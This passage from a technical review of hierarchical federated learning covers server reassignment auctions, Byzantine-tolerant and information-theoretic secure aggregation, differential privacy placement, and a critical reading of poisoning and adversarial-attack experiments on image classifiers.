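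3. Each system does a short trial run to estimate how much accuracy every team would add, and bids accordingly.
4. In the faster version of the auction, each team goes to the highest bidder with enough money and capacity, and the price is the highest losing bid.

Sorting the servers into teams first makes the auction manageable, because otherwise the number of combinations each system has to consider doubles with every additional unproductive server.

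Xiang and colleagues simulated three systems with ten group servers and 1,000 clients, and the scheme marked six servers as unproductive. Reassigning them raised accuracy per unit of cost by up to 12 per cent in the main comparison, although total costs also rose.

The auction was not designed to handle crashes. It could help a system replace a lost group server, but it would not help the lost server's clients. Each system also still has only one root server, and someone has to run the auction.

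The auction determines which system a group server joins, and the winning root server then decides the schedule and the final model. Clients stay with their group server, so they move to the new system without bidding themselves. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a reassigned server's model still contains information about its original users, which could weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

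### Group servers that lie, omit messages or halt

A backup server is little help if it is dishonest. *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with no root server that still works when some group servers are malicious and collude. The network is asynchronous, which means messages always arrive but may take any length of time, so a server can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow.

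The protocol has $n_a$ group servers and tolerates up to $t_a$ malicious ones, provided that

$$n_a \geq 3t_a + 1$$

Four servers can therefore tolerate one malicious server, and seven can tolerate two. Because malicious servers may never reply, an honest server moves on once it has $n_a - t_a$ replies, which is three when there are four servers. Any two sets of three of those servers share at least two members, at least one of which is honest. That honest server will not help unmask two different sums for the same group, so a malicious server can't subtract one sum from the other to expose a single client.

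A round has six steps:

1. A public function shuffles the clients into equal groups and assigns each group to a server, its coordinator. The function uses the round number as its starting point, so anyone can check the result and no server can pick its own clients.
2. Each coordinator sends its clients a model and a certificate that other servers have signed. The clients check the certificate and compute a gradient.
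3. Each client adds a little noise to its gradient and hides the result with a mask. It splits the secret behind the mask into one encrypted share per server and sends everything to its coordinator. It also sends every server a short signed message confirming that it has taken part.
4. The servers compare their lists of participants. Each coordinator then selects a fixed number of its clients, $\rho$, favouring those it has included least often, and forwards their encrypted shares.
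5. Each server adds up the shares it receives and returns the total. With $n_a - t_a$ totals, the coordinator can remove the combined mask and read the group's noisy sum, but not any single update.
6. The coordinators exchange their groups' sums, with proof that they are genuine. Each averages the sums from at least $n_a - t_a$ groups, and other servers check and sign the new model.

In symbols, client $i$ sends

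$$h_i = \bar{g}_i + A s_i + e_i$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the gradient after the client has limited its size, $e_i$ is the noise and $s_i$ is the secret. The public matrix $A$ stretches the short secret into a mask as long as the model. The client therefore has to split only the secret, which is far smaller than the update.

Shuffling the groups limits what a malicious coordinator can do. With one malicious server among four, a client has a one in four chance of being assigned to it in any round, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of being assigned to it five rounds in a row. In a fixed group, the malicious server could exclude the same clients throughout training.

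The selection rule in step 4 keeps slow clients from being excluded and also reduces the noise. Suppose each group has 300 clients and the coordinator includes 64 of them each round. Over 300 rounds, each client's updates would count about 64 times on average. Without the rule, a fast client might be included all 300 times and would have to add enough noise to cover all of them. The rule cuts the required noise by a little more than half, ignoring a small safety margin.

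### What the protection costs and assumes

In Google's original masking protocol, the number of messages each client handles grows with the number of clients. Here it grows only with the number of servers, and clients never have to contact one another or stay online to remove masks. The group servers remove the masks instead, and also verify and sign one another's results.

Del Pozzo and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits with a network of about 26,000 parameters. In one test with 1,500 clients and no added noise, the fast clients held only the digits 0 to 4 and the slow clients only 5 to 9. Without the selection rule, accuracy levelled off at 50 per cent because the model learned only from the fast clients. With the rule, accuracy fluctuated between 80 and 95 per cent.

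Tolerating more malicious servers slowed training, because dividing the same clients among more servers makes the groups smaller, which increases the noise. With a strict privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 3$, where lower values mean stronger privacy), a single server still reached 80 per cent accuracy within 300 rounds. The four-server version did so only at $\varepsilon = 5$ or higher. An earlier private method, FLDP, failed at these settings because it needed more noise, but with no noise it was three to five times faster than the new protocol. These tests measured how tolerating malicious servers affected training and did not include an attack by one.

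The guarantees also rest on several assumptions:

- Clients may crash but never lie, so the protocol does not stop a client from poisoning the model.
- Honest servers may be curious about the data, but they do not collude.
- The network never loses a message for good.
- The loss functions are strongly convex, which those of neural networks generally are not, although the tests used one.
- The data of the slowest clients can be left out without changing the best possible model.

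The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the test in which slow clients held half of the digits. The selection rule helps only if enough of those clients eventually respond.

Training can continue as long as three of the four servers are up. If all four are honest and each is up 99 per cent of the time, this condition is met 99.94 per cent of the time. But if one is malicious and stays silent, training needs all of the other three, which are up together only 97 per cent of the time. Running all four in one company's data centre would weaken this protection further, because a single intruder or dishonest operator could control more than one.

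The public function determines the groups, so no server can choose them. The coordinators choose which clients to include, but the other servers monitor these choices and refuse to help a coordinator whose selection looks biased. An honest coordinator's selection can occasionally look biased by chance, and that coordinator then sits out the round.

The servers never agree on one final model. Reliable agreement is impossible in an asynchronous network if even one server may crash, unless the protocol uses randomness or weakens the requirements in some other way. Each server finishes with its own certified model, close to the others but not identical. Someone must still choose which model to release, and the protocol does not specify who.

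## Hiding client updates from both group servers and the root server

A HierFAVG group server reads every update it averages. The protocol by Del Pozzo and colleagues hides individual updates, but each group server still learns the sum for its own group. Google's Aggregators also learn their group's sum, because the masks cancel within one group of phones. Hierarchical secure aggregation is stricter than any of these because group servers learn nothing about the updates, and the root server learns only the total over all groups.

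Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, worked out how much communication and secret key material this requires. In their network, $U$ group servers (which they call "relays") each serve $V$ clients. Each client adds a secret mask to its update and sends the result to its group server, which adds up what it receives and passes the sum to the root server. The masks sum to zero over the whole network but not within any one group, so they cancel only at the root. They assume that everyone follows the protocol, but that up to $T$ clients may share all they know with the root server or with one group server.

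### Two groups of two clients

Suppose there are two groups of two clients, each update is a single number, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. No client shares anything with a server, so $T = 0$.

| Client | Update | Mask | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| A2 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| B1 | 2 | −7 | 96 |
| B2 | 4 | −11 | 94 |

Group server A adds 10 and 16 and sends 26. Group server B adds 96 and 94 to get 190, which wraps around to 89. The root server adds 26 and 89 to get 115, which wraps around to 14, the true total of 3, 5, 2 and 4.

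Group server A can't work out its clients' updates from the messages 10 and 16, because every possible pair of updates fits those messages with some pair of masks, and all pairs of masks are equally likely. The root server receives 26, which is group A's sum plus 18, and 89, which is group B's sum minus 18. Without the 18, it can't tell whether the groups contributed 8 and 6 or, say, 1 and 13. Under Google's design, the Master Aggregator would see the 8 and the 6.

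This protection is information-theoretic, meaning it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Google's masks are generated from short seeds and are safe only while nobody can break the cryptography behind them.

### If the servers pool their messages

The example fails if the two group servers share the messages they received. A1's mask is the negative of B1's, so adding 10 and 96 cancels the masks and gives 106, or 5 modulo 101, which is 3 + 2. Adding 16 and 94 gives 110, or 9 modulo 101, which is 5 + 4. The servers then know the sums of two pairs of clients as well as the total. They would learn nothing more from the root server, because its two numbers come from the same four messages.

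Three independent masks would prevent this. If the first three clients use 7, 11 and 20, and the fourth uses the negative of their sum, −38, the messages are 10, 16, 22 and 67, which still add up to 14 after wrapping around. The masks all cancel only if every message is counted equally, so pooling the messages reveals only the total.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of security covers collusion between up to $T$ clients and a single server, either the root server or a group server, but not collusion between servers. The version with two masks meets this definition, so the third mask is not required. But if one company ran all the servers, it could compute the pair sums.

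Two other papers consider servers that do share information with each other. *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows several group servers to collude with one another and with clients, but assumes that the root server does not collude. Each client connects to $n$ group servers and sends each of them a message $1/n$ the size of its update, so its total upload is still the size of one update. The method works only while the numbers of colluding servers and clients stay below certain limits, and it can require large keys.

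*Private Aggregation in Hierarchical Wireless Federated Learning with Partial and Full Collusion* (Egger, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2023) also covers collusion by the root server, in a system whose group servers are mobile base stations. Under "partial collusion", clients may collude with base stations or with the root server, but the base stations and the root server do not share what they know with each other. Under "full collusion", clients, base stations and the root server may all collude. Each client splits its data among several base stations, at least one more than the number that may collude. If a client has three stations in range, all three are needed to recombine the pieces, and one may collude, the client has to send at least 1.5 times the size of its update.

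Counting stations is not enough, however, because a mobile operator that owns all three can pool their data whenever it likes. Even if the stations have different owners, the group servers may not be independent of the root server. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy*, Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) point out that the party training the model often owns the software that group servers run. A client may then have no reason to trust the group server more than the root server.

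### Colluding clients and the number of masks

A single client can also expose another client's update in the version with two masks. If B1 tells group server A that B1's mask is −7, the server can subtract 7 from A1's message of 10 to get A1's update, 3.

With the masks 7, 11, 20 and −38, group server A gains nothing useful if only one client reveals its mask. If both B1 and B2 reveal theirs, the server learns that those two masks add up to −18. Its own clients' masks must then add up to 18, and subtracting 18 from the masked total of 26 gives 8, the sum of its clients' updates. No choice of masks can prevent this, because the masks have to cancel for the root server to recover the total.

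Zhang and colleagues proved that the task is impossible whenever

$$T \geq (U-1)V$$

The right-hand side is the number of clients outside any one group. If all of these clients collude with that group's server, the server can reproduce every message that reaches the root server and compute the total itself, although it is supposed to learn nothing. In a network with only one group, the group server can do this without any colluding clients.

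This limit does not apply to the root server, which is allowed to know the total. If 99 of 100 clients revealed their updates to it, it could subtract them from the total to find the last one. Under the definition, this is considered unavoidable.

When $T$ is below the limit, the theorem gives four minimum quantities for each parameter of the model:

- Each client sends at least one number to its group server.
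- Each group server sends at least one number to the root server.
- Each client holds at least one secret number.
- All the clients' masks together contain at least $R$ independent random numbers, where

$$R = \max\{\,V+T,\ \min\{UV-1,\ U+T-1\}\,\}$$

Zhang and colleagues also built a scheme that reaches all four minimums at once. Its messages are no longer than unprotected ones, apart from any change in how the numbers are encoded, and the root server still receives $U$ messages instead of $UV$. The extra overhead comes from the keys.

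The term $V+T$ comes from the group servers. Each receives $V$ messages, and hiding them takes $V$ separate random numbers, plus $T$ more to make up for what colluding clients reveal. The term $U+T-1$ comes from the root server, which receives $U$ sums and may learn only their total.

For 100 clients in ten groups of ten, the formula gives:

| Colluding clients ($T$) | Independent random numbers per parameter |
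|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 60 |
| 89 | 99 |
| 90 or more | Impossible |

With a single server, hiding the updates of 100 clients takes 99 random numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reduction to the hierarchy, because the root server receives only sums, but it also depends on the servers not pooling their messages. If the group servers pool everything, they hold the same 100 masked messages as a single server would, so protecting against them again takes 99 random numbers.

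To make the masks, the scheme combines a small set of random numbers in many different ways. For three groups of two clients and $T = 2$, it starts from four random numbers $N_1$ to $N_4$. The first five clients receive masks of the form

$$N_1 + N_2 x + N_3 x^2 + N_4 x^3$$

with a different public value of $x$ for each client. The sixth mask is the negative of the sum of the other five. The first five are points on a random cubic curve. It takes four points to determine such a curve, so two colluding clients' masks say nothing about the masks of two others. The coefficients are chosen so that the same holds for the sixth mask.

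Clients may need different levels of protection. *Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Security Constraints and Arbitrary User Collusion* (2025) covers systems whose designers specify which updates to protect against which sets of colluding clients. The minimum number of random numbers needed is then typically a whole number plus a fraction found by solving a linear program.

### Who hands out the masks

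In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a trusted third party creates the masks and gives each client its own. This party never needs to see an update, but anyone with both its records and a group server's messages could read every update in that group. Clients therefore have to trust the third party, instead of their group server, to keep their updates private.

The third party must also deliver a new mask, as long as the model, for every update a client sends. If a client used the same mask twice, subtracting one masked update from the other would show how much its update had changed. In a run the size of Google's next-word training (1.4 million parameters and 3,000 rounds), a client that took part in every round would need 4.2 billion secret numbers, as many as it sends in masked updates.

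Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capacity of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys*, replaced these custom masks with independent keys, one for each possible set of $G$ clients. If $G = 1$, nobody else holds a client's key, so nothing can cancel it and the task is impossible. For larger sets, the minimum length of each key, as a share of the update's length, is the larger of $V/a$ and $(U-1)/b$. Here $a$ is the number of keys held by at least one client in a given group, since only these can hide messages from that group's server, and $b$ is the number of keys shared across groups:

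$$a = \binom{UV}{G} - \binom{UV-V}{G}$$

$$b = \binom{UV}{G} - U\binom{V}{G}$$

A key shared only within one group cancels at the group server and can't hide anything from the root.

For two groups of two clients and $G = 2$, the two terms are 2/5 and 1/4, so each key must be two fifths as long as the update. If an update has five parameters, each of the six pairs of clients shares two random numbers. Both clients in a pair use the same public matrix to spread these numbers over the five parameters, then one client adds the result to its update and the other subtracts it. Group server A receives ten masked numbers from its two clients. Five of the six pairs include at least one of those clients, and these pairs share ten random numbers in total, exactly enough to hide the two updates.

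The six keys contain 2.4 random numbers per parameter, compared with 2 in the custom design, but they have the advantage that members of a set could agree on a key among themselves, as pairs of phones do in Google's protocol. Lu and colleagues still assume that a trusted party hands out the keys.

Their security conditions also don't cover collusion. If B1 gave its keys to group server A, only three of the five useful keys would remain secret, leaving six random numbers, which can't fully hide ten values. Larger sets are more vulnerable to collusion. With $G = 4$ in this network, all four clients would hold the same key, and any one of them could expose everyone's updates.

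Practical protocols avoid the third party by offering only ordinary cryptographic security. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-server system whose clients set up their secrets once and derive new masks from them in every round. A small, randomly chosen set of clients helps the server remove the masks at the end, and the other clients can leave after sending one message. The system tolerates a malicious server as long as fewer than a third of these helpers drop out or collude with it. Training on a set of handwritten characters took about 40 minutes, compared with roughly 3.5 hours using the protocol by Bell and colleagues. *Flamingo* has no group servers, but since the root server needs only the sum of the masked updates, group servers could in principle add them up before forwarding the result.

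### When a client drops out

Zhang and colleagues' scheme needs a message from every client. Suppose B2 goes offline before sending its 94. The root server receives 26 and 96, which add up to 122, or 21 modulo 101. The three remaining updates add up to only 10. The extra 11 is A2's mask, which B2's message would have cancelled.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion*, add a second round of messages to repair the sum:

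1. Clients send their masked updates, and the group servers combine those that arrive.
2. Each group server reports which of its clients responded. The root server makes a list of all the clients whose updates reached it and sends the list back through the group servers.
3. The clients on the list send a second, usually shorter message. The group servers combine these messages, and the root server uses the results to remove the leftover masks.

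More clients and group servers may drop out during the repair. If at least $U_0$ groups always survive with at least $V_0$ clients each, the task is possible exactly when

$$U_0V_0 > T$$

The second message must then be at least $V_0/(U_0V_0-T)$ times as long as the update. Suppose there are ten groups of ten clients, and at least seven clients survive in each of at least eight groups, which guarantees 56 survivors. If up to 20 clients may collude, the second message must be at least 7/36 of the update's length, or about 19 per cent. If 55 may collude, it must be at least seven times as long as the update, and at 56 the task becomes impossible. Tolerating both heavy dropout and heavy collusion therefore requires more communication.

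Li and colleagues also prove that updates stay hidden even if servers eventually receive messages from clients and group servers that had seemed lost. Google's protocol uses its second mask to guard against such late messages. Li and colleagues' proof does not cover a root server that sends different lists of survivors to different clients, and their protocol still needs a trusted key generator.

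### What the group server can no longer do

A group server that receives only masked numbers can't train its own group. In the first example, group server A holds the sum 26, which gives an average of 13, but the real average of its clients' updates is 4. If it sent the 13 back as a group model, its clients would continue training from a meaningless value.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They leave out the case where a group server recovers its own group's sum, although that would allow training within the group and less frequent contact with the root. Hierarchical secure aggregation therefore keeps the three layers of HierFAVG but loses the group rounds that made HierFAVG fast. In the HierFAVG simulation, 60 training steps with ten averages took 3.9 seconds, because only the last average went to the root server. If all ten had gone to the root, the training would have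 taken about 15 seconds under the same assumed delays.

The group server also can no longer judge its clients. GeoFL, *FoggyTrust* and the police system all rely on group servers reading individual updates to weight or filter them. Masks that cancel within a group would already prevent the group server from seeing individual updates, but it would at least see the group average.

| Arrangement | Group server learns | Root server learns | Group rounds possible? |
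|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | Every update in its group | Each group's sum | Yes |
| Masks that cancel within each group | Its group's sum | Each group's sum | Yes |
| Masks that cancel across groups | Nothing | The total | No |

A group server can still alter the result or block it. If group server A sends 36 instead of 26, the root server recovers 24 instead of 14. The root server cannot detect the change because any number from 0 to 100 is a plausible masked sum. If A sends nothing, the root server is left with 89, which is useless by itself. In the scheme without a repair round, any group server can therefore stop training for everyone. The theorem covers neither case because it assumes that all servers follow the protocol.

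Someone designing a hierarchy for speed or regional control would probably prefer masks within each group. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend this arrangement and advise keeping groups small to limit the work. In their tests, secure aggregation took 2 to 30 seconds per round, depending on model size. Masks across groups suit a system whose group servers exist only to reduce traffic to the root.

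### Noise from clients or from the group server

Masks don't limit what the total reveals. If the root server in the first example already knows three of the updates, the total of 14 gives it the fourth. Differential privacy deals with this by adding noise to the result. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contribution, and any set $S$ of possible results,

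$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The contribution can be one record, one person's data or a whole organisation's data, depending on what the system is meant to protect. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, changing one contribution can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. The noise must also grow with the largest change that one contribution can make, so clients first "clip" their updates, shrinking any that exceed a set size.

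Averaging helps in two ways. In a group of $m$ equal clients, one client can move the average only $1/m$ as far as it can move its own update. When the clients add noise independently, much of it cancels, so the noise in the average, measured by its standard deviation, is $1/\sqrt{m}$ of what each client added. The table shows the effect for $m = 100$, where 1 is the noise a client would need if someone could see its update on its own.

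| Who adds noise | Amount added | Noise in the group average | What the group server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, relying on nobody | 1 per client | 0.1 | Fully protected updates |
| Each client, relying on the others' noise | 0.1 per client | 0.01 | Lightly protected updates |
| A trusted group server, once | 0.01 on the average | 0.01 | Clean updates |

*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* gives a $\sqrt{m}$ advantage for a trusted group server, based on comparing the second and third rows, where the noise per client scales as $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/m$. This can be misleading, because the group average and the model have the same noise in both cases. Accuracy suffers in the first row, where clients also want protection from the group server.

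In the second row, if half of the clients tell the root server what noise they added, the server can subtract it, leaving the remaining clients with only about 71 per cent of the noise they were relying on.

Some groups may trust their server while others don't. *Differentially-Private Multi-Tier Federated Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, in which a group server counts as trusted only if all of its clients trust it. Clients send updates without noise to a trusted server, which adds noise before passing the result to an untrusted server above it (the third row of the table). Under an untrusted server, every client adds its own noise (the first row). In the paper's analysis, the variance of the noise (the square of the standard deviation) falls as $1/m^2$ in trusted groups and as $1/m$ in untrusted ones.

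Chen and colleagues' rule applies to the whole group, so if even one of 100 clients distrusts the group server, all 100 have to add their own noise, and the noise in the group's average rises tenfold. The noise would rise less if only that client added its own.

Even with noise added, group servers still average their clients' models and send the results back between contacts with the root, whether or not the clients trust them. An untrusted group server therefore has a usable, though noisier, group model. It could also tamper with that model, since Chen and colleagues assume that nobody replaces or corrupts the information in transit.

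Chandrasekaran and colleagues had earlier tested adding noise at each of the three levels, with 100 clients per round and ten groups. Their group servers ("super-nodes") could be existing equipment, such as home routers or base stations, or clients elected by their peers. They advise against electing a new client every round, because each elected client sees sensitive information. The table gives the $\varepsilon$ they report with respect to the root server.

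| Dataset | Clients add noise | Group servers add noise | Root server adds noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 3.06 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 2.48 | 7.48 | 24.80 |

Models trained with noise at the group servers were nearly as accurate as those with noise at the root, and on the CIFAR datasets they were more accurate than those with noise at the clients. The results support a middle option, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The privacy figures come from a formula that divides the root server's $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{10}$ for ten groups and by $\sqrt{100}$ for 100 clients. This gives 7.84 for the CIFAR datasets, so 7.48 is probably a mistake. The formula also assumes an $\varepsilon$ below 1, but most of these figures are higher. An $\varepsilon$ of 24.80 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 59 billion,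 which is almost no privacy guarantee. Each setting had only one training run.

### Matching the noise to the size of the group

When clients rely on one another's noise, those in small groups need to add more. Many systems nevertheless give every client the same amount, which has to be enough for the smallest group. The *Topology-Aware* paper proposes a method called Fulcrum that sets the amount separately for each group. If all clients carry equal weight and information from other clients exposes every group equally, the noise per client is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the saving in total noise variance is

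$$1 - \frac{\text{number of groups} \times \text{size of the smallest group}}{\text{number of clients}}$$

For 50 banks split across six countries in groups of 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the formula gives a saving of 88 per cent. An operator can calculate the saving before any training. If all groups are the same size, the saving is zero.

In the main experiment, 96 clients trained for ten rounds with a target $\varepsilon$ of 0.99. Each client stands for an organisation, and the guarantee covers its whole dataset. The two tasks were binary classification, one of CIFAR-10 images and the other of news articles. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

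| Group sizes | Images, same noise for all | Images, Fulcrum | News, same noise for all | News, Fulcrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal groups | 82.9% | 82.9% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 24, 24, 24, 12, 12 | 79.8% | 84.1% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| 60, 20, 8, 4, 4 | 69.5% | 84.3% | 65.2% | 77.4% |

The largest accuracy gains were 14.84 points on images and 12.16 on news. Groups of equal size gained nothing, as the theory predicts. Giving the reduced noise to the wrong groups lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points in the most uneven layout, so the gain depends on matching noise to group size.

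When organisations differ in size, the number of clients in a group is a poor guide, because one large hospital can dominate its group's sum. Fulcrum also considers the clients' weights. In tests with realistic size differences, it beat a rule based only on the number of clients by about 4 points in the most uneven layout.

Part of the gain comes from reducing protection for clients who previously had more than the target required. With the same noise for all, clients in the group of 60 had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.229. Fulcrum raises this to 0.99, the same as everyone else's. That meets the stated target, but an organisation in the large group might reasonably object.

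The method is also limited to small models for now. The successful tests trained only a final layer on top of an existing network, and even then accuracy was well below the 97.2 and 93.8 per cent that the models reached without noise. With a network of about 500,000 parameters trained from scratch, the noise kept accuracy at the level of guessing.

Fulcrum assumes that clients trust their group server to see their updates. In the most uneven layout, a client in the group of 60 adds only about a quarter as much noise as before, so a curious group server can see its update more clearly. The paper proposes adding masks that cancel within each group, so that the group server sees only the group's sum. The noise calculation stays the same.

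If masks cancelled across groups, the root server would see only the total, so each client could rely on the noise of all 96 clients instead of just its own group's. By the paper's formula for equal clients, if one unit of noise variance is enough to hide a client, the 60-20-8-4-4 layout needs a total of 24 units when every client adds the same noise, 5 with Fulcrum (one for each group) and 1 with masks across groups. Masks across groups give the most accurate model for the same protection from the root server, but only if the group servers give up their group models and the clients accept whatever arrangement supplies the masks.

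## What compromised clients and group servers did in attack experiments

Filters against poisoning need access to the individual client updates that secure aggregation hides. Whether a system should give up some privacy to allow this filtering depends partly on how much damage attackers can do without it.

Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, measured the damage from attacks on centralised federated learning and two hierarchies in simulations with 100 clients. The root server averaged models 20 times in every arrangement, but the lower servers averaged more often, so clients in the hierarchies trained more.

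| System | Servers below the root | Training spells per client slot |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | None | 20 |
| Three-level | 20 group servers with 5 clients each | 40 |
| Four-level | The same 20, under 4 upper group servers | 120 |

The clients learned to classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, which the researchers divided unevenly among them. In each test, 1, 5 or 10 of either the clients or the 20 lower group servers were malicious. Alqattan and colleagues assumed that nobody compromised the root server or the four upper group servers, so they did not test attacks from the most powerful positions.

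They tried four attacks during training:

- In a backdoor attack, clients change the labels of selected training images so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to particular inputs and behaves normally otherwise.
- In random label flipping, clients scramble their labels to make the model worse in general.
- In client sign flipping, clients reverse the sign of every parameter they send, so that 4 becomes −4.
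- In server sign flipping, group servers do the same to their averages.

### Backdoors did best in the deepest hierarchy

The backdoor succeeded most often in the four-level system, less often in the three-level system and least often in centralised federated learning. In all three, it succeeded more often when there were more malicious clients. Errors on ordinary images barely changed, so an operator who checked only the model's overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

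The backdoor also worked better when all the malicious clients were in an area that two group servers covered, where a client has two chances of being picked for training. Ten attackers can also fill two groups of five, and in such a group no honest client dilutes the poisoned updates until the group's model is averaged with others at the next level up.

Alqattan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the hierarchy itself. However, clients in the four-level system trained six times as often as those in the centralised one, which gave the attackers six times as many chances to train their backdoor into the model. In *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, Alqattan acknowledges that more frequent aggregation amplifies targeted attacks. The extra training may also explain why the four-level system was the most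 accurate of the three without an attack. A centralised run with 120 rounds would have separated the effect of the layers from that of the training, but neither work reports one.

The defence Neural Cleanse greatly reduced the backdoor's success in every system. It looks for neurons that an attack seems to have affected and removes them from the finished model. The root server can apply it to the global model before sending the model out, without seeing any client's update, so it is one of the few defences here that would also work with secure aggregation.

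### Untargeted attacks by clients

Random label flipping had little effect. On MNIST, ten malicious clients raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. This is plausible, since the other 90 clients trained on correct labels. Alqattan and colleagues also credit client selection, because only a small share of clients take part in each round and attackers are often left out. But they also write that the selected clients stay the same throughout training, so it is unclear how much selection contributed. They add that capping the size of each client's dataset would limit how much poisoned data an attacker can introduce.

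Sign flipping was more dangerous. Ten malicious clients severely damaged the centralised system, whose error rate on CIFAR-10 appears from the thesis's charts to have been around 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Both hierarchies were damaged much less, even when all the attackers were in an overlapping area. Alqattan and colleagues explain this by repeated averaging, which they say smooths out extreme updates. But averaging in stages does not by itself change the result, so at least as likely an explanation is the extra training between root averages, which gives honest clients more time to repair the model.

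The difference between the two client attacks suggests that a client's power depends on what it can send. A client that can send any update it likes has far more power than one that can only corrupt its data, because the latter must still produce its update by training. Some designs therefore try to limit clients to data poisoning.

### The unexplained result for group servers

When ten of the twenty group servers carried out sign-flipping attacks, the three-level system's error rate rose by at most 0.4 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, error rates rose by 3 to 4 points in both hierarchies. Alqattan and colleagues take this as evidence that hierarchies are robust to malicious servers.

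Simple arithmetic suggests that the attack should have destroyed the model. Suppose that all twenty group servers have equal weight and that one parameter would be 4 in each of their models. If ten of them report −4, the root server computes

$$\frac{10 \times 4 + 10 \times (-4)}{20} = 0$$

The group models differ in practice, but they all start from the same global model, so most of each parameter should still cancel. A network whose parameters are all zero gives the same output for every image and would get about 90 per cent of them wrong. If the servers flipped only the change since the last round, those changes would roughly cancel, and the model would stay close to its random starting point.

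One possible explanation is that far fewer servers were malicious. The text of both works gives the number of malicious servers as 1, 5 and 10, but the thesis labels the same axis as a percentage. Ten per cent of 20 is only two servers, and the average would then be

$$\frac{18 \times 4 + 2 \times (-4)}{20} = 3.2$$

Every parameter would shrink by a fifth. In networks of the kind used here, this makes all the outputs smaller but mostly leaves their order unchanged, so the model would usually pick the same class, which would fit the small rise in errors. However, 1 per cent of 20 is not a whole server, so the label may have been meant for the client attacks, where numbers and percentages are the same. Flipping ten of 100 clients would also shrink the average by a fifth if all 100 took part, yet that attack severely damaged the centralised system.

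Unequal weights could also have weakened the attack. The algorithm in the thesis weights each group by its number of training examples, so ten malicious servers with very little data between them would have little influence. To shrink the average by only a fifth, their groups would have to hold about a tenth of all the data, and nothing in either work suggests that they did.

Neither the paper nor the thesis explains why the attack failed, and the setup instructions for the published code, *HFL-attacks*, do not mention it. Until someone repeats the test, it is poor evidence that a hierarchy can withstand an attacker who controls half its group servers.

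The Fashion-MNIST figures also warrant caution because they are improbably good. In one test, the four-level system misclassified only 0.90 per cent of clothing images that an attacker had altered, whereas ordinary averaging in the *FoggyTrust* experiments misclassified 11 per cent of unaltered images.

### Attacks on the finished model

That test belonged to another set of experiments, in which the attacker does not interfere with training but makes small changes to the images that the finished model classifies. Some of these attacks require full access to the model, which every client in federated learning has. Alqattan and colleagues tried six methods, and five of them raised the error rate to between 80 and 100 per cent. The exception was a method that places a conspicuous patch on the image. The arrangement of the servers made little difference.

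The clients then trained on altered images with the correct labels, a defence known as adversarial training. The table gives the average error rate over the six attacks after this training. The last column is for a model trained on all the data in one place.

| Dataset | Centralised federated | Three-level | Four-level | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.95% | 6.73% | 1.96% | 2.92% |
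| Fashion-MNIST | 4.59% | 3.04% | 2.93% | 3.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.42% | 43.90% | 41.59% | 33.10% |

The four-level system did best among the federated systems, but it also had the most training. The three-level system came last on MNIST, which suggests that the extra layers were not what helped. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the model worse at classifying unaltered images.

### What the root server can tell from an average

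In a hierarchy, the root server has little chance of identifying a malicious client. Suppose four honest clients in a group each send 1 and an attacker sends 6. The group server averages these values and reports 2. If other groups report values between 0.5 and 2.5 because their data differ, the 2 looks normal, although the 6 would have stood out in a list of individual updates.

A more extreme update might make the whole group look suspicious, but the root server still could not identify the source. It would receive the same value of 2 if all five clients had honestly sent 2, or if the group server had fabricated the number. It could only reduce the group's weight, which would also reduce the influence of the four honest clients, or query the group server, which may itself be compromised.

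The group server therefore has to check individual clients, and the root has to check group servers. Medians illustrate how important it is to have both checks. The median is the middle value in a sorted list, or the average of the middle two if the number of values is even, so a few extreme values cannot move it far.

Suppose there are 20 groups of five clients, each client sends one number, and attackers may send anything. A server that takes the median of all 100 numbers is safe against up to 49 attackers, because the two middle values still lie within the range of the honest ones, but 50 attackers can move the result as far as they like.

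If each group server takes the median of its five clients' updates and the root takes the median of the 20 group results, attackers need to control ten groups. Three clients can control a group's median, so 30 attackers are enough if there are three in each of ten groups. If the group servers take plain averages instead, one attacker can control a group's result, so ten attackers in different groups are enough.

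| How the servers combine the values | Attackers needed | Where they have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 | 1 | Anywhere |
| Median of all 100 | 50 | Anywhere |
| Median in each group, then median at the root | 30 | Three in each of ten groups |
| Average in each group, then median at the root | 10 | One in each of ten groups |
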